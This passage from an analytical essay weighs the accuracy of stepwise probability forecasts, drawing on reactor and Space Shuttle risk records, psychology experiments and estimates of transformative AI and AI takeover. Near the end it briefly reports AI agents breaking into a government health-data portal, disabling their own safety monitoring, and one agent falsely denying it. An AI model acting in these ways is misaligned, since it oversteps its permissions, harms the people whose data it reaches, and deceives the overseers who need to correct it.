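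Lewis and colleagues also found errors that exaggerated the risk. The calculations barely accounted for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and they often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Rasmussen's team had also "smoothed" the results by adding a tenth of the probability of each size of radioactive release to the sizes next to it, which raised the total.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed both kinds of error. It disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once, and after five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor. They were relying on a pump not designed for the job. They repaired the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely. WASH-1400 didn't identify fire as an important way for an accident to start, but it also underestimated how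 well the staff could cope with one.

Rasmussen's team had added an analysis of the fire to its final report. The last four valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air, but the analysis assumed that valves fail at random times and calculated a 63% chance that these would have failed sooner than they did. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

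An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that WASH-1400's average core-melt risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also estimated that WASH-1400's stated uncertainty was off by a factor of 13.

### Near misses and meltdowns

If an accident requires three independent failures, and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the first two will happen together about 100 times for every accident. Engineers can therefore learn about accidents from near misses, which Lewis and colleagues urged the Commission to study. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Commission started a programme to study near misses that summer, as the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes.

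Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. The programme screened 19,400 reports of incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and listed 169 as significant. Minarick and Kukielka estimated the chance that a few more failures in such incidents would have led to severe core damage, then combined the estimates. They arrived at 1.7 to 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure.

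This large gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the estimate came from three events: Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire, and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. Reviewers questioned the absolute figures, which also depended on judging how close each near miss had come to disaster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* estimated a lower frequency for 1980 and 1981.

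Actual meltdowns give a smaller discrepancy. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three accidents with core melting in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000, or four times the WASH-1400 estimate:

| Estimate or record | Reactor-years per core-melt accident |
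|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | 20,000 |
| WASH-1400's stated range | 4,000 to 100,000 |
| American near misses, 1969–79 | 220 to 590 |
| World record to 2012 (three accidents) | 5,000 |
| World record to Chernobyl (two accidents) | 2,000 |

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If accidents happen independently, the usual 90% interval for the rate runs from one in 18,000 reactor-years to one in 1,900. At the WASH-1400 rate, the expected number of accidents by 2012 was about 0.75, and the chance of three or more was 4%. The WASH-1400 estimate was therefore probably too low, but the observed rate is within its stated range.

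The rate also depends on what is counted. Three reactors melted down in the Fukushima accident, and counting each damaged core separately makes the rate about one in 3,000. But WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled designs, which excludes Chernobyl's. The count also ends soon after an accident, which makes the rate look higher than if it had ended just before one.

Benjamin and colleagues think WASH-1400 was fairly accurate for the risks it included. They classify only Fukushima as an accident of a known kind, which gives a rate of one such accident in about 15,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island became serious mainly because of poor control-room instruments, and Chernobyl because operators did things that analysts hadn't considered. This explanation is plausible, but a rate based on one accident is very uncertain, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would classify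 Fukushima differently.

The record contradicts the strongest claims that the estimate was cautious. A core-melt risk 12 times lower would have meant less than one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. In 1981, before two more accidents occurred, the article *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* concluded from operating experience that the estimate couldn't be too low.

WASH-1400 was better at identifying which failures mattered. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the Commission's research and regulation didn't reflect this. Six months later, Three Mile Island lost its normal water supply, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

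### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman then reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he wrote, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

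The managers had reached that number by "engineering judgment", not by multiplying too many stages. They had rejected numerical methods and argued that a vehicle with people aboard necessarily had a chance of success very close to 1. A safety officer had looked at past rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature solid-fuel rocket, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, so the risk per flight would be double.

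Over the years, other people made more formal estimates, which Benjamin and colleagues collected. In 1982, the J. H. Wiggins Company relied on engineering judgment and gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, Weatherwax made more use of data on past failures and gave about 1 in 35. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, which broke up on its return in 2003:

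| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Working engineers, 1986 | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| NASA's partial assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| NASA's full assessments, 2003–10 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

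If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The engineers' 1 in 100 gives a 39% chance. Weatherwax's estimate looks somewhat pessimistic, but even at that rate the chance of two losses or fewer was about one in four. The later assessments deserve less credit for matching the total, because they came after one or both accidents. The flights after 1995 do provide a test of that year's figure of 1 in 131. NASA flew about 60 more times and lost one Shuttle, and at 1 in 131 the chance of at least one loss was a little over a third.

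The risk also changed over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of earlier launches, including 1 in 12 for the first. Hamlin found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights, then dropped sharply after the two accidents, and was almost ten times lower by the end. It rose at least once, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris hit the Shuttle.

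The 1 in 12 figure may be too pessimistic. If every flight had carried that risk, the Shuttle would have had only a 12% chance of safely completing the 24 flights that preceded the *Challenger* disaster. That chance is low enough to be a reason not to treat the estimate as a measurement, but not low enough to reject it.

Benjamin and colleagues use the same model to estimate that just before *Challenger* the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. This was mostly because the assessment would have underestimated the probability of known types of failure, not because it would have left some out. Engineers already knew that the rubber seals in the rockets could fail in cold weather, as they did on *Challenger*, and that foam from the tank could damage the Shuttle, as happened to *Columbia*.

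Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier Shuttle flights, and NASA officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to being reassured by the first shot in Russian roulette. Someone who started out thinking risks of 1 in 35 and 1 in 100,000 per flight equally likely should have favoured the lower one by only two to one after 24 safe flights. NASA's managers updated too much on earlier successes, whereas critics of stepwise estimates worry that people update too little.

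### New and familiar rockets

New rockets fail much more often than established ones. Benjamin and colleagues looked at the first five launches of each of 15 types of launch system and report that 21 of the 75 failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all launches of the systems they studied was 7%. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) explain that risk assessments usually describe a mature rocket, from which engineers have removed many early faults.

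The American Delta rocket was an exception. Its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Most of the hidden faults had already appeared by Delta's first flight, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that known risks accounted for nearly all of its early failures. A calculation limited to those risks would therefore have been about right.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest multiplying the calculated risk by two to ten for a complex system that has never operated. The multiplier should be larger if the technology is new, the schedule is tight and managers put cost ahead of safety. They use five for the early Shuttle. The evidence for these numbers is thin, since it comes mainly from a few space programmes, and Benjamin and colleagues recommend using other data where available.

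### Branches missing from a fault tree

People may find it hard to notice that a list of failures is incomplete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Other groups received the diagram with three of the six main branches removed.

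People who noticed that branches were missing should have moved the probability of those branches to "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave that category a probability of 8%. In one shortened version it should have risen to 47%, but people gave it only 14%. In another it should have risen to 61%, but they gave it 23%. Car mechanics also greatly underestimated it.

Some participants may have reinterpreted the remaining branches, for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. That would be sensible with an incomplete diagram, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The result is an unpacking effect in reverse, and it suggests that adding a line for "other" causes won't make up for a branch nobody thought of. People can also give "other" causes too much probability, as Kaufman probably did in his lines for "other" problems with cryonics.

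### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a complete fault tree can contain a mistake in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility can matter more than the risk that was calculated. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

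Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the calculated risk. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

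One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, so their prediction would have been wrong even if their arithmetic had been perfect.

The formula also shows how confident NASA's managers needed to be in their reasoning. Suppose that, if their reasoning was wrong, the Shuttle had the same 1 in 50 chance of failure as an ordinary rocket. For the total chance of failure to be no more than 1 in 100,000, the chance that they were wrong had to be at most 1 in 2,000. Their engineers' disagreement alone should have kept them from being that confident.

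The same correction changes a larger probability much less. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6%, for example, rises to 5.3%, about double, if there is a 10% chance that his argument is badly flawed and catastrophe would be 30% likely in that case. The correction also depends on how likely catastrophe is if the argument fails, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. If that probability is 1%, the estimate falls slightly, to 2.4%.

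### Estimates without component data

These records support two of the complaints about stepwise estimates. Engineers have missed links between failures, and they have left out or underrated ways for accidents to happen. The best available comparisons suggest that these errors made careful calculations for reactors and the early Shuttle too low by a factor of about four or five.

But multiplying an estimate of AI risk by four or five would be a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues say their multipliers apply only if the known part of the risk agrees with data from similar systems that have operated for a long time, and Carlsmith had no such data for any of his premises. His probabilities are also far too large to need a correction as big as the one two pumps can need. The smallest of his six is 40%, so even if he had ignored every link between his premises, the probability of the whole sequence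 couldn't be more than 40%, which is about eight times his 5.1%.

Lewis and colleagues defended the use of personal judgment in WASH-1400 because engineers applied it to individual steps that resembled failures they had seen. They thought such judgment could cause very large errors only "where there is no experience at all". No one has experience with most stages of an AI takeover, so a stepwise estimate of AI risk could be much less accurate than WASH-1400. But the engineering record doesn't show that such an estimate would be too low.

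The record also does not support judging the whole outcome directly. Managers who did that produced the worst Shuttle estimate, while the engineers and Weatherwax, who paid more attention to past failures, were much more accurate. But the managers had strong reasons to want a low number, so their failure is only weak evidence about how well an impartial person would do.

Where data are lacking, Lewis and colleagues recommend giving a range instead of a single number, provided the range is narrow enough to be useful. If engineers had a range for a pump's failure rate as wide as Carlsmith's 0.1% to 40%, they could narrow it by testing more pumps, but there is no equivalent test for most of his premises.

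## How accurate stepwise forecasts have been

A fair test of stepwise forecasts would compare many of them with what happened and with forecasts of the same events made without listing stages. Nobody has done this for forecasts with as many stages as those in disputes about AI. Psychologists have compared the two methods on smaller problems, more thoroughly for estimates of quantities than for estimates of probabilities.

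### Experiments with quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and asked them for numbers that almanacs list. Some people estimated each number directly. Others estimated components that multiply to give it. The table shows how far off the typical answer was for seven of the ten questions, so that 2 means twice or half the correct number:

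| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Estimating in parts improved estimates for five of the six questions whose answers ran into the millions or billions, but made them less accurate for three of the four with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment. Working in parts cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 for six very large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller quantities on which people roughly agreed.

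Their explanation is that people have poor intuition for very large numbers, and a good breakdown lets them avoid such numbers. A breakdown helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which they weren't for Argentine immigration. Errors in the same direction also compound, so two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high.

Probabilities can be extreme too. MacGregor and Armstrong put the chance that an American will die of botulism next year at one in 100 million. If their result carries over to probabilities, multiplying should help most with events that unlikely. It would then help somebody who thinks an AI takeover is a one-in-a-million event, but it might make the estimate worse if the right answer is 5% or 50%. An estimator would therefore need to know roughly how likely a takeover is before choosing the method.

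A second experiment found no significant benefit from breaking estimates into parts. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a range of values for each of several almanac quantities, including a middle value and values so extreme that the truth should lie beyond them only 1% of the time. One group judged the quantities directly, another used a breakdown the experimenters supplied, and a third invented its own. Neither breakdown significantly changed the accuracy of the middle values or the calibration of the ranges.

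People who judged directly tended to guess too low, while people who used either breakdown tended to guess too high. Critics of stepwise estimates predict the opposite, but they are talking about probabilities, which behave differently from quantities when multiplied. A component of a quantity can be overestimated by a factor of ten. A stage that is 90% likely can be overestimated by only ten percentage points, but underestimated by much more.

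### Experiments with probabilities

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) ran the closest test of the method itself, in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They had 36 people forecast real events, including compound events. They then calculated each compound forecast from the person's own marginal and conditional probabilities, and compared it with the person's direct forecast of the same event. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

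Wright and colleagues expected compound events to be harder to forecast than simple ones, but they found very little difference. They concluded that untrained forecasters may do as well by judging a compound event as a whole. This counts against the claim that breaking an event into stages makes people more accurate, but it doesn't support the claim that multiplying the stages' probabilities makes them much less accurate. The study had 36 forecasters, too few to reveal a small difference.

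Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, did find an advantage in splitting a problem. They gave business students 32 general-knowledge questions. The students gave some answers directly and reached others by using a related event to split the problem. The split answers were more accurate and changed less when the students answered the same questions again.

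This looks like good news for stepwise estimates until one sees what the students were combining. To judge whether a football team will win its next match, you might ask whether its best player will be fit. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will be, and the team has a 70% chance of winning with her and a 40% chance without her:

60% × 70% + 40% × 40% = 58%

The sum includes the cases in which the related event doesn't happen, which a stepwise estimate leaves out. The method tested in the experiment therefore can't omit routes to the outcome, which is what critics say stepwise estimates do.

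The sum also reduces the effect of mistakes. If the 70% should have been 80%, the answer moves by only six points. *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* attributes the advantage partly to random errors cancelling out. Errors have a larger effect when stages are multiplied. If each of six probabilities has an independent random error of about 10% of its size, the product will typically be off by about a quarter. Such errors make the product unreliable, though not too low on average. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* works out the general relationship between the benefit of a breakdown and how accurately people can judge its components.

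The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* describes a search that found almost no studies of the method Carlsmith, Silver and Kaufman used, which forecasts a yes-or-no event by multiplying probabilities. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how little research there had been in 25 years. Most of the successes in that review come from splitting a series of past figures into a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation, which has little in common with multiplying the probabilities of a catastrophe's stages. According to the review, a breakdown can also reduce accuracy, because the parts may be less familiar than the whole and because people get tired of answering questions.

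### What good forecasters do

Almost the only evidence from forecasting tournaments is a 2016 comment by one of Kaufman's readers. The reader had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, and recalled that the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had just told people to avoid was one that the top forecasters there "would use all the time". According to the reader, nobody had thought it inaccurate.

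This is one person's memory, without scores to support it. Good forecasters also tend to compare several methods, so they may have multiplied stages and then moved the answer towards something more sensible. Still, if the method were as bad as he thought, it would be odd for people with excellent records to use it constantly without anybody noticing that it made their forecasts worse.

Ted Sanders, one of the two people who estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2043, won a top prize in SciCast, a science and technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 participants. The questions he remembers were about topics such as the efficiency of a new type of solar cell and whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a certain date, and most resolved within months or a few years. Sanders wouldn't put much weight on these successes as evidence for a ten-stage forecast covering 20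 years.

### Stages with counted frequencies

Multiplication works well where people can count how often each stage succeeds, as in the business forecasts known as conversion funnels. Kaufman cited these forecasts in the method's defence. He said they "do pretty well" and are much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no figures.

Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop. Of these, 200 look at a product, 50 of the 200 put it in their basket, and 20 of the 50 pay. The rates are 20%, 25% and 40%, which multiply to 2%, the share of visitors who paid. Adding more stages, such as typing in an address, doesn't change the result, because the intermediate counts cancel.

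Drug development is a more serious example. The trade group BIO (2021), in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, counted how often experimental drugs moved from each phase of testing to the next:

| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly a test of safety | 52.0% |
| Phase II, a first test of whether the drug works | 28.9% |
| Phase III, a large trial | 57.8% |
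| Approval by the regulator | 90.6% |
| All four | 7.9% |

These chains avoid all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. The Phase III rate of 57.8% comes only from drugs that reached Phase III, so it is conditional on success in the first two phases, and nobody has to imagine that success to estimate it. The rate already reflects whatever those drugs have in common, such as being effective. A company normally can't sell a new drug without the regulator's approval, so there is hardly any way to reach the market outside the listed stages. And the 90.6% comes from counting outcomes, so it hasn't been pulled towards the middle by a forecaster's caution.

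Even here, 7.9% is the right forecast only for an average drug. An analyst who adjusts the four rates for a particular drug has to guess how much to change each one, and might count the same weakness at every phase. The drugs in Phase III during those ten years were also mostly different from those in Phase I, so multiplying the rates would give the wrong forecast for new drugs if standards had changed.

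Someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% for each of the four stages would have got 6.3%, which is close to the right answer, even though the guesses for Phase II and approval would have been badly wrong. This is a reason not to judge the method by whether a single final probability looks right.

### Ten stages to transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had no such counts when they entered their estimate in Open Philanthropy's AI worldviews contest in 2023. For them, transformative AI meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. Their ten conditional probabilities were:

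| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and produces them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
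| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and remarked that any framework with ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They argued that they had avoided the fallacy because their stages were general enough to cover different kinds of AI and they had adjusted the later numbers in both directions. For example, in a world on its way to transformative AI, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also thought war and regulation more likely to interfere.

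Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most detailed reply. He mainly objected that a strength in one stage can make up for a weakness in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and smarter AI can work with clumsier robots. He compared the estimate to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the sum is above average half the time, because large values can offset small ones.

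Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional. Christiano rightly said that this didn't help. In his example the five quantities are independent, so the conditional probabilities are all 50%. Their product, 1 in 32, is the correct probability that all five conditions are met, but the outcome can happen without all of them. This omitted-route problem was unusually damaging to the forecast because nearly every stage had a way around it.

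Christiano also thought the list obscured the most important possibility, that AI would speed up research before it could do everybody's job. Sanders agreed that this was probably their biggest disagreement. He said the world might look much as the paper described if AI improved itself more slowly than Christiano expected.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10²⁰ or 10²¹ calculations a second, and that AI had only a modest chance of managing with a thousandth of that by 2043. Christiano compared this estimate with self-driving cars. He pointed out that driving uses perhaps a tenth of the brain, while the computers in these cars do about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If the paper's reasoning were right, it would be very surprising that the cars work at all.

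Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his mind. He answered that self-driving cars were still much worse than people at learning a new route or obeying a firefighter who waves them away from a burning car, and that these abilities might need far more computing.

Neither man's record is conclusive. In 2018 Sanders gave a 90% chance that nobody would be able to buy a self-driving car by 2025, and expected taxi services to spread slowly from city to city. In 2017 Christiano guessed that people would be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but they could do so in at most one. Sceptics of technology are sometimes right, and a forecaster can be much too optimistic without multiplying probabilities.

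### How those stages stand in December 2026

Nobody can score the 0.4% forecast yet, because its deadline is 17 years away, but some of its early stages look considerably more likely than they did in 2023.

The first stage requires algorithms that could learn nearly any human task. The Remote Labor Index, a rough measure of progress, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. That is far from nearly all work, and the index includes no physical jobs, but very little of the 20-year period has passed.

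The third stage's 16% lowers the total more than any other number. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if the first AI able to do a person's job cost $25,000 an hour, the cost would fall to $25 in less than three years. Costs may fall more slowly for harder work, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that an AI can do a job. But the stage assumes the algorithms already exist, so 16% now looks hard to defend unless they arrive very late.

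Robots have made less obvious progress, and Sanders's doubts about them have held up better. He wrote that he would see no reason to change his forecast if, by 2030, self-driving taxis were common across the United States but privately owned self-driving cars were still rare. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that Sanders expected to cause trouble.

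The stages about shocks will resolve last. Regulation has already interrupted progress once, but only for 19 days, which is too short to decide what happens by 2043. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they were available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

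Here is how the estimate changes if the early stages turn out to be certain and the other numbers stay as they were:

| Stages treated as certain | Chance of transformative AI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms | 0.7% |
| Algorithms and learning | 1.7% |
| Algorithms, learning and cost | 10% |

Even complete success at the first three stages would leave the total at about one in ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were supposed to assume that success when estimating the other seven probabilities. Anyone who already had cheap, fast-learning, human-level AI would surely put robots above 60% and chips above 46%, at least with several years left before the deadline. Their overall estimate was probably too low when they made it, both because of the 16% figure and because there were ways around the stages. But they were forecasting an extreme outcome, and 5% or 10% would still have been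 defensible in 2023.

### Carlsmith's incentives and the hope of a warning

Carlsmith's premise that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems has also become easier to judge. He gave it only 80%, because specialised tools might handle most tasks instead. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Fortune reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026).

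This money is being spent on agents weaker than the systems Carlsmith described, and demand could still shift to another kind of AI before those systems exist. Even so, little remains of the doubt that led him to leave a 20% chance that the premise was false. Critics who thought 80% was too low were right, though this premise was among those that affected his total least.

Several low estimates of AI risk depend on a frightening accident leading people to stop dangerous AI, which Bentham's Bulldog gave a 60% chance. Events in 2026 also offer some evidence about this. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor. In October,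 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Nobody shut the technology down, and the strongest response from within the industry has been a call to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that governments require outside testing and have the power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

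These incidents killed nobody, so they are poor substitutes for the near miss that Bentham's Bulldog had in mind. A government that would shut AI down after a massacre might well respond this mildly to a data breach. Suppose the chance of such a mild response was 70% if governments would act after a real near miss, and 90% if they wouldn't. His 60% estimate should then fall to 54%. Someone who thinks small incidents reveal a lot about how governments handle large ones would lower it further.

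### Low forecasts made without stages

If stepwise reasoning were the main cause of low estimates, people who judge the whole outcome should give much higher ones. The best-known evidence comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which Sanders won a prize. Participants gave a probability for each outcome directly, argued in teams, and revised their answers.

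In the institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. The superforecasters gave very low numbers even though the question didn't lead them to multiply a list of stages, though some may have done so privately.

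In the only large stepwise exercise of this kind, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, one at a time. Their direct overall estimate was about 1%. Two groups with similar records, asked different questions, thus both gave low answers, so most of the disagreement between superforecasters and people like Soares must come from their beliefs about AI.

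Those beliefs have a mixed record. The tournament also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, having given it nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did, but both groups had thought it very unlikely.

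These forecasts were also direct, so people underestimated a development in AI without dividing the forecast into stages. Critics should therefore be careful about blaming the method whenever a stepwise forecast of AI turns out too low. Underestimating progress is also a different mistake from underestimating danger, since someone could have expected the gold medal and still thought that AI would remain under control.

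### Which forecasts people remember

Yudkowsky had two examples when he named the fallacy, and one of them is still unresolved. Kaufman replied that more cases were needed to tell whether the method helps or hurts. He asked for successes as well as failures, and readers supplied a handful of cases. When people used the label again in 2023, in discussion of the 2043 estimate, Kaufman said that treating it as an established fallacy had been very premature.

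Silver's forecast became famous because Trump won. Thousands of people must have multiplied a few probabilities and correctly concluded that a business plan or an unlikely candidate would fail, but hardly anyone wrote about it. Defenders of the method also select their examples. Allyn-Feuer listed several of his correct predictions beside the 2043 estimate, including one that the Hyperloop, a proposed train in a vacuum tube, wouldn't work as designed, and acknowledged that some of his others hadn't turned out so well.

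*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes an experiment that four people could finish in under six hours. They would divide 70 forecasts among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each, working in stages on a randomly chosen subset and using another method for the rest. Random assignment is useful because people might otherwise use stages mainly for questions that already seemed unlikely. But 70 forecasts are too few to show whether stepwise forecasts of unlikely events are too low. If 35 of them were stepwise forecasts of 2%, the expected number of events would be 0.7 if the forecasts were right and 1.75 if the true rate was 5%.

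Telling a 2% rate from a 5% rate would take about 300 unrelated forecasts. The chance that 11 or more of the 300 events would happen is about 4% if the true rate is 2%, and nearly 90% if it is 5%.

A researcher would also have to choose the sample before anyone knew the outcomes. The sample could include every forecast with explicit stages that appeared on certain websites before a certain date, with several forecasts of one event counted as a single case. Someone else should estimate each outcome directly, without seeing the stages. The researcher should also record whether the outcome happened even though a listed stage had failed, to measure the effect of omitted routes separately from that of inaccurate probabilities.

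Estimates for the late stages would be the hardest to test, and critics distrust them most. A chain of six stages at 50% each has only a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the sixth stage, so three hundred such chains would give about nine chances to check the estimate for that stage. Researchers could get more checks by choosing chains whose stages are likely, or by asking forecasters for new estimates each time a stage succeeds and comparing these with their original ones.
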